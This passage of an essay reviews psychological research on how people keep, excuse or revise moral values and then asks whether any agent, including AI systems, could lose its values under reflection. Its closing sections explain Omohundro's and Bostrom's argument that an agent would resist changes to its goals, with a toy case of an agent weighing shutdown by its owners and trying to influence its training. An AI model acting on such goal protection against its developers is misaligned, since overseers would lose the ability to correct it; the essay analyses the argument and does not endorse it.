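In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They added a group who wrote about other things the university might change.

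| Group | Support for the policy beforehand (1 to 9) | Average change | How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 1.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 1.62 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Free choice made no detectable difference to opinions, although the students who could refuse did feel much freer. Arguing for the policy made opinions of it more favourable by about half a point, or 0.31 standard deviations. Dissonance could explain this, since these students also felt more conflicted. But if discomfort drives the change, the most conflicted students should have changed most, and among those who had freely argued for the policy, the most conflicted ended up liking it least. This doesn't rule out dissonance, because students who hated the policy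 to begin with probably also found the essay most uncomfortable. A simpler explanation is that students who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees find some of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues accept that this is plausible but point out that it doesn't explain the discomfort.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that people lower a standard to match what they have done. Even after arguing for the policy, students rated it about 2.6 out of 9 on average, so most still opposed it. Writing an essay on request is also hardly a breach of a moral value. In a more relevant study in 1958, Judson Mills asked schoolchildren how bad cheating was before and after a contest in which they could cheat. Those who cheated tended to become more lenient, and those who resisted tended to become stricter. However, the children chose whether to cheat, so those who did may already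 have been changing their minds.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people rarely need to change their standards, because they can stop a standard from applying to what they are doing. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. These are four of the main ones:

- **Relabelling.** An army calls the civilians it has killed "collateral damage".
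- **Shifting responsibility.** A bank clerk who sold a customer a ruinous loan says that his manager told him to.
- **Minimising harm.** Ruth tells herself that chickens hardly feel anything.
- **Blaming the victim.** A man who pads his expenses says that his employer is too mean to deserve honesty.

Some of these claims may be true. A manager who orders a clerk to sell bad loans, for example, does share the blame. But a claim is suspicious when the person making it would not accept it from anyone else, or did not believe it until they needed it.

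In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and colleagues, students chose how strong a shock to give a group of people for making poor decisions. Students who overheard an assistant call the group "animals" chose stronger shocks than students who heard nothing about the group. Dehumanising people is another of Bandura's eight mechanisms, and the experiment suggests that it can weaken restraint before anyone has done anything wrong.

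It is harder to show that people disengage after a breach. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) surveyed staff at American prisons that carried out executions. Those who took part in the killing used such justifications more than those who comforted the families did. They may have adopted the justifications to cope with the work, or the prisons may have chosen people who already thought that way. To find out, researchers would need to question the same staff before and after their first execution.

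### Forgetting and misremembering

Ruth would need no excuse if she forgot the meal. In *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, Kouchaki and Gino (2016) reported that, across nine studies with more than 2,100 participants, people remembered their own unethical acts less clearly and vividly than other acts. They called this "unethical amnesia" and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster*, thought it helped explain why people behave dishonestly repeatedly.

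Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, object that a dim memory can still be accurate. Only one of the nine studies measured accuracy. Its 88 participants imagined cheating or not cheating in a chemistry exam, and a week later answered 18 true-or-false questions about the story. Those who had imagined cheating got 14.37 right on average, compared with 15.23 for the others, a barely statistically significant difference.

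Stanley and colleagues repeated this study twice, then ran a version about a driver who hits a parked car and either leaves a note or doesn't.

| Study | Participants | Correct answers, unethical story | Correct answers, ethical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 14.37 | 15.23 |
| First repeat | 228 | 13.15 | 12.52 |
| Second repeat | 232 | 13.15 | 13.24 |
| Parked car | 228 | 13.11 | 12.68 |

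None of the new differences was significant, and two of the three were in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time* lists one other attempt to replicate the paper's findings, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, which also failed.

There is also some doubt about the original data, because Harvard found that Gino had committed misconduct in other work. In the Many Co-Authors project, her co-authors report where their data came from. The project's *Memories Of Unethical Actions Become Obfuscated Over Time* records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for three of the nine studies. Maryam Kouchaki, the other author, said she had never had the raw data for those three. She therefore can't vouch for the data, though this is not evidence that anyone altered them. The study that Stanley and colleagues repeated was not one of the three.

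*EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed* gives some independent support to the claim about vividness. Participants rated their memories of doing wrong as less vivid than their memories of doing right, but the wrongs had also happened longer ago, which may explain part of the difference. Participants also said the wrongs were less intentional than the good acts, which looks more like an excuse than forgetting.

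People may also remember their behavior as better than it was. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* found that people who had divided money with a stranger tended to remember being more generous than they had been. This happened mainly among people who had given less than they considered fair. They seem to have changed their memory of what they gave while keeping their standard of fairness, which fits the stable-values view. It fits the appearance view equally well if they mostly wanted to think of themselves as fair.

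### Making people face their own hypocrisy

If values survive a breach, reminding people of both the value and the breach should improve their conduct. Psychologists test this with a two-step procedure called hypocrisy induction. First, participants publicly support a standard, for example by signing a petition or recording a video for a campaign. Then they recall times when they didn't live up to it. Researchers compare the participants' later behaviour with that of people who completed only one step or neither.

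In *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992) ran an experiment with people using a campus sports centre. Some answered questions that reminded them they had wasted water in the shower, some publicly urged others to take shorter showers, some did both, and some did neither. A researcher then secretly timed their showers. People who had done both showered for a little under four minutes on average, compared with about five minutes for people who had done neither. The averages for the two groups that had done only one fell in between.

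Timing people secretly makes it less likely that they were trying to impress the researchers, though other people in the shower room may have influenced them. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* pooled 38 studies, nine of them unpublished, and also found that the procedure improved both what people intended to do and what they did. Too few studies had measured discomfort to tell whether people changed because they felt bad.

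The first step seems to matter a lot. The effect was moderate in 16 studies that strongly emphasised the standard, and small or absent in 19 that emphasised it weakly. Reminding Ruth of Friday's chicken may therefore do little unless she also thinks about why she objects to factory farming. This research is good evidence that people can still act on a value after breaking it, but weaker evidence of what they do when left alone, because most people don't record a campaign video after breaking a value.

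### Moral cleansing and moral licensing

Some psychologists think people keep something like a moral bank account. After doing wrong, they do good to restore the balance (moral cleansing), and after doing good, they feel entitled to do something worse (moral licensing). Someone who donates to an animal charity, for example, may then find it easier to eat chicken.

Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) asked a small group of students to write about themselves using flattering, unflattering or neutral words, then invited them to give to charity. Students who had used unflattering words gave an average of $5.30, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $1.07 for flattering ones. A Dutch team later tried three times to repeat findings from this research, the last time with 940 Americans, and did not find the licensing effect, in which people act less morally after being reminded of their good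 qualities.

Early meta-analyses gave more support to moral licensing. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reports that the first, by Blanken and colleagues, put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. If so, a person who has just done something good will behave worse than a person who hasn't about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is effectively zero.

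*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, may explain why the results vary so much. It pools 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and finds an average effect of 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. After correction for publication bias, there was still moderate evidence of licensing among observed participants. The appearance view would predict this, because a good deed gives Ruth credit with other people only if they know about it. If she were balancing a private account, being watched should not matter much.

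Sometimes a good deed leads to another good deed instead. Donnelly lists studies suggesting that this is more likely when the first deed required a sacrifice, when it happened long ago, or when people see it as a commitment rather than as progress towards a goal. These conditions come from separate studies, and researchers don't understand them well. The last one would fit Ainslie's account, though, because Ruth has more to lose by eating chicken if she sees each refusal as part of a rule.

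None of these averages measures cleansing, and the evidence on it is harder to summarize. Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2014) found that people who had just lied for money were more willing to give to charity, but less so if they were asked later. If that is typical, many people make amends only while they still feel guilty, and Ruth's donation on Saturday is weak evidence of what she will eat in a month.

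### Whether small breaches grow

People who break a value for their own gain may break it more seriously the next time. Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues (2016) had 80 people repeatedly advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of coins. Participants exaggerated more and more when they could gain by it, but their dishonesty did not grow when it would help only the partner at their own expense. The researchers scanned 25 of the participants and found that the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded less to later lies. The more the response fell, the more the next lie tended to grow.

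One explanation is that people get used to lying, so guilt restrains them less each time. Or participants may just have learned that nothing bad happened when they lied. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether anyone became more dishonest afterwards.

Other findings conflict on whether people need to work up to serious wrongdoing. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) found that people cheated more when the reward for cheating rose gradually than when it jumped. But Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that participants in a bribery game were more likely to pay a large bribe when they could do so at once than when they had to start with smaller favours. They suggest that a single serious act may be easier to justify than a series of acts. So dishonesty can grow with repetition, but serious wrongdoing doesn't have to start with small breaches, and Ruth's second helping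 won't necessarily lead to a third.

### Intact, weaker or narrower

A person who breaks a value most likely keeps it but applies it to fewer cases. Ruth can still believe that cruelty to animals is wrong while deciding that dinners at other people's houses don't count. This would explain why people who have acted badly still respond to reminders of their standards, and why they often excuse or misremember the act instead of arguing that such acts are acceptable. It also fits Bandura's account better than a simple weakening of the value does. But the evidence is indirect, because most of these experiments measured one attitude or one kind of conduct, usually within hours or weeks. A better study would ask people which of twenty situations a value covers, wait for some of them to break it, and ask again a year later.

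A narrower value can be much weaker in practice. If Ruth exempts her friends' houses this year, restaurants next year and her grandmother's cooking the year after, she may end up eating as much chicken as anybody else. She would still say factory farming is wrong, and she might refuse to buy a factory-farmed chicken for herself.

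## Whether reflection makes human values steadier

Ruth may never have thought about the exceptions she is making. If she did, she might decide that they are excuses and go back to her old rule, or that the rule was too strict. On the stable-values view, reflection should bring her conduct closer to her values, while on the appearance view it should mainly improve her excuses. Moral philosophers think about values for a living, so they are an obvious group to study.

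### What ethics professors say and do

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, all in five US states. The professors rated acts as morally good or bad and then answered questions about their own conduct. The researchers also looked up voting records and sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students.

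| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated giving 10% of income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Rated regular voting as good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
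| Votes per year in state records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Rated not consistently answering students' emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average number of replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in what the two groups had eaten the evening before could be due to chance. Ethicists may still eat less meat than the other professors. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference in evening meals is about 10 percentage points, and twice as many ethicists said they ate no meat from mammals.

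Some of these answers are probably too flattering. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three test emails, only 31 per cent replied to all three. Some professors later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they knew. Of the people who reported eating meat once a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the previous evening, though we would expect at most 14 per cent. Ethicists were about as prone to giving flattering answers as everyone else, so this shouldn't affect the comparison much.

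If reflection brings conduct into line with values, ethicists' opinions should predict their behaviour unusually well. This was true of voting, where the correlation between how good professors considered voting to be and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. But ethicists did not vote more than the others, so they may have adjusted their opinions to fit their habits. For charity, the correlation between what professors thought people like them should give and what they said they gave was lower for ethicists (0.33) than for professors outside philosophy (0.62). Ethicists seem to have reached a more demanding view of charity without giving more. Across all the issues, the three groups were about equally consistent.

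These comparisons can't show what effect reflection had, because the researchers did not follow people as they became ethicists. People who choose ethics may start out behaving worse than average, and reflection may bring them up to the average. Or perhaps ethicists think about moral theory at work but think about their own conduct, such as what they eat, no more than other people do. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, present the findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral opinions and conduct. The challenge seems more serious for conduct than for opinions, since ethicists' opinions about eating meat differed greatly from other people's.

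Another team repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the vast majority of issues, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than other professors. The exception was meat, which ethicists condemned more and reported eating less. However, the American and European samples differed more than ethicists and their colleagues did in either place. Where and when professors live may therefore affect their diet more than whether they teach ethics.

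### An ethics class about meat

The philosophers Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) ran an experiment that avoids the problem that people choose whether to study ethics. They split 1,332 students from four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The other group did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second.

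The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. In the group that had discussed meat, the share of larger purchases ($4.99 or more) that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the other group it stayed at 52 per cent. In a second experiment, only half of the students saw a film of factory farms. The share fell from 51 to 42 per cent among students who had studied the topic and did not change in a comparison group. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and students who hadn't seen the film changed their opinions as much as those who had.

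The changes in opinion are large enough to explain the changes in diet. In the first experiment, the class seems to have persuaded about 14 students in every 100. If those students had been buying meat 52 per cent of the time and stopped completely, while nobody else changed, purchases containing meat would have fallen by 0.14 × 52, or about 7 percentage points. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 0.17 × 51, or about 9 points. Both figures match the observed falls. Probably many students just cut down a little, but the results show that a change in moral judgment can come with a change in conduct of similar size.

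This is some evidence against the appearance view, because receipts are fairly private and the students could seem thoughtful in class without giving up meat. Some may have eaten with friends from the same class, though. The experiments also lasted weeks rather than years, so the students may have gone back to their old diets later. That would help explain why these results differ from those for professors, although a difference of 7 points at dinner would also have been too small for the survey of professors to detect reliably.

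The class changed some students' judgments, but nobody measured whether their new judgments were steadier than their old ones. People's judgments about difficult cases change from week to week even without teaching. To show that reflection makes these judgments steadier, researchers would need to find that they change less often after people reflect.

### Whether philosophers escape the effects of order

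If people's moral values are steady, the order in which they consider dilemmas should not affect their verdicts. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by giving philosophers and other people pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, and in another by pushing a man in front of it. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so they may have been fitting their principles to verdicts that depended partly on the order.

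In 2015, the same researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion on it. These studies tested only judgments about imaginary cases, but they suggest that the kind of reflection philosophers practise doesn't stop order from affecting their verdicts on such cases.

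An order effect can exist even if order changes only a minority of answers. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, proposes a way to measure how often order changes an answer. In an earlier study, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told participants about Nick, who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the friend version first. The difference is 22 percentage points, so a participant chosen at random had about a 22 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer in the other order.

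The chance that a person's answer depended on the order varies with the answer they gave. Among 100 people who heard about the friend first, 34 did not think the lie to her was worse. About 22 of those 34, or 65 per cent, would have thought so if they had heard about the stranger first. The other 66 would have given the same answer in either order. These estimates assume that order moves people in only one direction. If it moves some people each way, their changes partly cancel out, and the true share of answers that depend on order is higher than 22 per cent.

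Demaree-Cotton argues that an effect must be large enough to make people's judgments too unreliable to trust. That seems right for a single judgment, but reflection usually consists of many judgments, each building on the last, so small effects can add up. If each of five steps had an independent 22 per cent chance of going differently, all five would come out the same only 29 per cent of the time (0.78⁵). This calculation doesn't predict how reflection will go, because real steps are not independent and people can go back and correct them, but it does give people a reason to reconsider their earlier conclusions.

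### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to reconsider moral values. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes a person who begins with the moral judgments she is most confident in and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she can revise either one. She keeps revising until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In what he later called wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them.

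Suppose Ruth accepts three claims:

- It is wrong to make a dog suffer for the sake of a slightly better dinner.
- It is fine to pay for a chicken to suffer for the same reason.
- There is no morally important difference between the dog and the chicken.

They can't all be true. She could stop eating factory-farmed chicken, find a difference between dogs and chickens, or decide that she had been too sentimental about dogs. Any of these changes would make her consistent, so she needs some other reason to choose one. Under Rawls's method, she would give up the claim that is hardest to fit with everything else she believes. But she has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong feeling about a particular case, and two sensible people could decide differently.

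The usual objection to reflective equilibrium is that someone who starts with bad judgments may only organise them better, so a cruel person could end up with a consistent theory of cruelty. Wide reflective equilibrium partly answers this, because it requires him to consider the best arguments against his position and facts about his victims. It is also hard to see an alternative, since people who reject the method have to rely on some of their own judgments to criticise it. That is a good reason to use the method, but not a reason to expect everyone to reach the same equilibrium.

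### The values a person would have in ideal conditions

Some philosophers hope that full information and clear thinking would settle what consistency cannot. They argue that what is good for a person depends on what she would want under those conditions. On this view, Ruth's true values are her idealised values, the ones she would have after some specified ideal process of reflection. Bernard Williams gives an example that shows the view's appeal. A man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He would not want to drink it if he knew.

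But Ruth's problem is only partly ignorance. Facts about chickens' minds might settle whether chickens suffer, but they wouldn't settle how much that suffering matters compared with kindness to her grandmother. Critics have also questioned whether the idea of full information makes sense.

David Velleman (1988) pointed out that there are many ways to bring the same facts to mind. Ruth could read statistics about factory-farmed chickens, see a photograph of one, or read a story about a farmer who would lose his living without them. All three could be accurate, yet each could move her differently. Anyone who holds that her values depend on a vivid awareness of all the facts has to specify which way of presenting them counts.

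David Sobel (1994) argued that to compare different lives, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and that someone who knows some lives can't know certain others this way. Part of what it is like to live in an Amish community may be never having known anything else. The ideal Ruth could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But she would then be judging the sheltered life from memory, when she was no longer sheltered, and she might remember it as dull when it had not been.

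Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that a person would have any reason to listen to her ideal self. To appreciate every kind of life, Ruth might have to become braver, colder or more patient than she is. The resulting person would have Ruth's history but perhaps not her character, and Ruth could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should determine what is good for her.

Peter Railton's version of the theory offers a partial answer. It is based on what the informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want, not on what the informed Ruth would want for herself. Similarly, a doctor can advise a patient to take a medicine that the doctor doesn't need. This deals with differences between the two Ruths' circumstances and tastes, but Rosati's worry remains because the informed Ruth still has to care about the right things.

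A better reply is that Ruth can ask whether she would still approve of her dinner if she had visited the farm, slept well and heard the best argument from someone who disagrees. She doesn't have to imagine knowing everything. She has good reason to trust these improvements because she can see what each would correct. This test won't give her a complete list of her true values, but it still allows that she could be wrong about what she wants.

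### Which ideal to choose

Even the modest reply needs a way to tell improvement from mere change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the idea that most people's values would converge if they reflected "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". He also argues that there are many procedures for idealising even one person's values, and that they may give different results.

He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers a universe of intricate, unconscious light patterns to one full of happy puppies. Perhaps this being has understood something that he can't, or perhaps it has lost touch with everything he cares about. If a person's true values are whatever the ideal procedure produces, we can't judge that procedure in the normal way, by whether it gets the right answer, because there is no separate right answer to check it against.

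Ruth could choose the procedure she now thinks best, but she may be torn between several, and her present preference could be as mistaken as any of her other opinions. She could instead choose the procedure her idealised self would approve of, but this is circular, like holding a vote on which voting system to use. This test is also too easy to pass, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed will probably approve of brainwashing.

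Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are best treated as advisers, and that at some point a person has to choose what to value. He also considers a reply that seems to me stronger than he allows.

Different ideal versions of Ruth may disagree about much, but hardly any plausible one would want to torture cats. A value is robust to reflection if she would keep it, in substance, after reflecting in any reasonable way. Some of her values can be robust in this sense even if no single procedure settles all the others.

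### When the order decides the outcome

A simple example shows how a value can fail to be robust. Suppose that Ruth finds that honesty, loyalty and mercy conflict, and that three of her motives rank them differently:

| Motive | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of fairness | Honesty | Loyalty | Mercy |
| Attachment to friends | Loyalty | Mercy | Honesty |
| Pity | Mercy | Honesty | Loyalty |

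Ruth compares two values at a time and chooses the one that most of her motives favor. Honesty beats loyalty by two to one, because fairness and pity both favor it. Loyalty beats mercy and mercy beats honesty by the same margin. These preferences form a cycle, so no value beats both of the others.

If Ruth settles one conflict, drops the loser and then compares the winner with the remaining value, the result depends on where she starts:

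| First conflict | Winner | Second conflict | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty or loyalty | Honesty | Honesty or mercy | Mercy |
| Loyalty or mercy | Loyalty | Loyalty or honesty | Honesty |
| Mercy or honesty | Mercy | Mercy or loyalty | Loyalty |

Suppose someone prefers honesty to loyalty, loyalty to mercy, and mercy to honesty. If she compares two of these values and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. She could reason without a mistake and still put mercy first only because a question about honesty and loyalty happened to come up first.

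Real values would avoid this in several ways. If pity ranked loyalty above honesty, loyalty would beat both other values and win in any order. No circle can form if there is at least one value that none of the three motives ranks last. If each of the six possible rankings were equally likely for each motive, a circle would arise only one time in 18, though the chance rises with the number of values.

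Ruth would also escape if she took account of how strongly each motive favours each value. These scores fit the same rankings:

| Motive | Honesty | Loyalty | Mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of fairness | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Attachment to friends | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Pity | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 7 |

Honesty now wins regardless of the order in which she adds up her motives. But this works only if she can measure them on a common scale, which is difficult. A simpler precaution is to revisit conflicts she has already settled. She would then discover the circle and at least know that her first answer had depended on the order.

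### Extrapolating everyone's values

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed idealising the values of humanity as a whole and making the result the goal of a very powerful AI. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The proposal relies on these wishes only where they agree, and makes it easier to block a shared wish than to establish one.

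This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but it means the proposal gives little guidance if people's wishes diverge. Writing about artificial minds, Yudkowsky himself says that the choice of goals, unlike a question of fact, has "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning a mind could settle on any of several sets of goals and see no reason to change them. Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to people, whose motives are also tangled and who also start from different places.

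People with very different moral theories agree on many ordinary cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules mostly think that giving to charity is good and that stealing from the poor is bad. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to railway lines that share a route through the city and then separate. Two utilitarians may agree about almost everything until one concludes that the best future contains as much happiness as possible and the other concludes that it contains no suffering, even if that means no life at all.

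Defenders of extrapolation can answer that these are extreme cases and that people have similar bodies and feelings and share much of their upbringing. They can also point out that nobody has observed ideal reflection, so the evidence for divergence is as weak as the evidence for convergence. Both points are fair, but they give more reason to expect agreement on familiar matters, such as gratuitous cruelty, than on what to do with the distant future. Factory farming may fall in between. Yudkowsky's scheme extrapolates only human wishes, so chickens would benefit only if people who knew more would care about them.

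### Reflection and corruption

Ruth's values may change for reasons that have little to do with argument. Transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, are the clearest case. According to L. A. Paul (2014), people can't know what these experiences are like until they have them. Before having a child, Ruth might dread giving up her evenings of campaigning for animals, but afterwards she might not miss them. She would see this change as a loss beforehand but not afterwards, so she can't decide whether to have a child just by asking which outcome she values more.

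Agnes Callard describes a more deliberate kind of change, which she calls aspiration. As Ammann explains, an aspiring person has only a partial grasp of something good and works to appreciate it fully. For example, someone may want to become courageous before she understands everything that is good about courage. Callard thinks this is rational, even though the person cannot yet give the reasons she will have later.

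Ammann argues that we can judge such changes by how they come about, without first deciding whether the new values are better. In her example, a man who finds jazz boring suspects that he is missing something, listens to it for weeks and comes to love it. A woman also comes to love jazz, but only because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Only the man's change seems legitimate. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

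The ethics class about meat looks mostly legitimate by this test. Students had to do the reading, but they could argue with it and eat what they liked afterwards. The test gives odder results for parenthood and upbringing. Parents can't reverse the decision to have a child, and children don't direct their own upbringing, but we would not call all parental love or childhood values corrupt. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account, and it is more useful for recognising manipulation than for defining reflection.

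Another test is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If an article defending meat-eating had raised the students' meat purchases by 7 points, we should suspect that they were following whatever they had read last. Nobody seems to have tried this. This test isn't decisive either, because values can depend on circumstances without being corrupt, as when people come to love whichever town they grow up in.

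The hardest cases pass both tests. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers from altruists into egoists through its content. Ruth can stop reading whenever she likes. If she finishes it, she will think it improved her understanding, but if she hears about its effects beforehand, she may refuse to read it in order to protect her present goals. Neither reaction is obviously unreasonable, and more information about the novel won't show which is right.

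Most of Ruth's decisions are easier than this. She can consider the arguments about chickens in more than one order, make the best case for the side she dislikes, and be suspicious if her conclusion suits her appetite. She can also wait a month and think it through again, preferably when she isn't hungry.

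## What follows for the values of any agent, including AI systems

If Ruth can profess a value for years, make exceptions to it and perhaps argue herself out of it, the same might happen to any agent that thinks about its values. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or some AI systems. The inference has four steps:

1. People break their moral values and sometimes revise them.
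2. They do this because their values are compromises among competing influences, and reflection can upset a compromise.
3. Any agent that can reflect has values of the same kind.
4. So any agent's values may fail under reflection, meaning that it would give them up, in substance, if it examined them carefully.

The first step combines two claims. Research on cheating and obedience clearly shows that people break their values, but there is much less evidence that thinking makes them revise those values. The class on the ethics of meat seems to have persuaded only a minority of students, and adults' values usually change little over the years.

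The second step depends on the compromise view. If the stable-values view is right, we can learn about Ruth's appetite from her dinner, but very little about what she would conclude if she thought harder.

The third step, which generalises from one species to every possible agent, is the weakest. The word "may" in the conclusion is ambiguous, which makes it easy to miss how much depends on this step. If "may" means only that we can't rule out failure, we hardly need evidence about people. The stronger claim, that every agent's values have a real chance of failing, requires a cause of failure that every agent shares.

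### Which human causes other agents must share

An agent doesn't have to discount the future steeply. Ruth's preference reverses on Friday evenings because she discounts hyperbolically, but it would be easy to write a program that discounted exponentially or not at all.

An agent doesn't have to care about approval either. People do because they depend on one another, but an agent with nobody to impress would gain nothing from it. However, developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that people like. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo includes appearing trustworthy without deserving trust among the things that people disapprove of but often reward by mistake. An AI system could therefore learn to seek approval without having evolved in a group.

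Separate systems for speech and action also seem to result from how natural selection built us. A designer could give an agent one set of goals that controlled both. Still, it may be hard to separate values from the rest of a mind. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) argues that a human value is not one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may briefly feel warmth but not go back to spending time with them. tsvibt answers "Maybe!" to the question of whether a more cleanly designed mind would have its values in one place. That uncertainty seems right, since nobody has built such a mind to check.

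Limited knowledge is different, because every real agent has it. Ammann's argument that people keep meeting things they have no view on applies equally to a machine. Ruth's rule about factory farming doesn't cover meat grown from cells in a tank, and there may be several reasonable ways to extend it. This supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. Any limited agent may have to extend its values when it meets something new, which is different from giving them up.

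### Why an agent might protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent would try to keep its goals as they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar argument and called the tendency "goal-content integrity". Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve, so it would have a strong reason to prevent the change.

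The important point is that the agent judges the change by the goals it has now. Suppose it could keep its goal or switch to a new one:

| | Value by the present goal | Value by the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 10 | 2 |
| Switch to the new goal | 4 | 30 |

The agent keeps its goal because 10 is more than 4. The 30 makes no difference, since it would matter only to an agent that had already switched goals. Someone who refuses to read a novel because it turns altruists into egoists reasons the same way.

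An agent might still change its goals in some cases. If its owners would otherwise shut it down, leaving it unable to achieve anything, switching is worth 4 and refusing is worth 0. Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust or cooperate with it.

The argument also assumes that the agent has foresight. Suppose an agent makes twelve small changes to its goal, each of which looks harmless but lowers its score by 0.5 on the original standard. If the agent overlooks these losses, its score will fall from 10 to 4 without the agent choosing that outcome. Ruth could lose most of her rule in the same way by making one exception at a time.

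The agent must also control changes to its own values. Children don't choose their upbringing, and an AI system doesn't normally choose how its developers train it. It might try to influence its training, but it could still lose a goal it wants to keep.

The most important assumption for anyone comparing agents with people is that the agent has one settled goal. If the agent is itself a compromise, like the collection of parts in Kulveit's model, there may be no single present standard by which to judge a change. Suppose that it has three motives and decides by majority vote:

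| | First motive | Second motive | Third motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drop the third | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The first two motives gain by dropping the third, so the agent drops it, although the total is 12 either way. Each motive behaves as Omohundro would predict, but the agent as a whole loses one of its values. If every motive had a veto, all three would survive. Once the third is gone, neither remaining motive can outvote the other, so the agent may be more stable than before.

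Goal preservation is a good reply to the claim that every agent's values are fragile, but it applies mainly to agents whose values have already settled. It doesn't explain how values settle or show that the settled values are good, since an agent with a terrible goal would have the same reason to protect it.

### How reflection might simplify values

Ngo's theory is about what happens before that point. He defines value systematization as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives answers where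 the intuitions were unclear.

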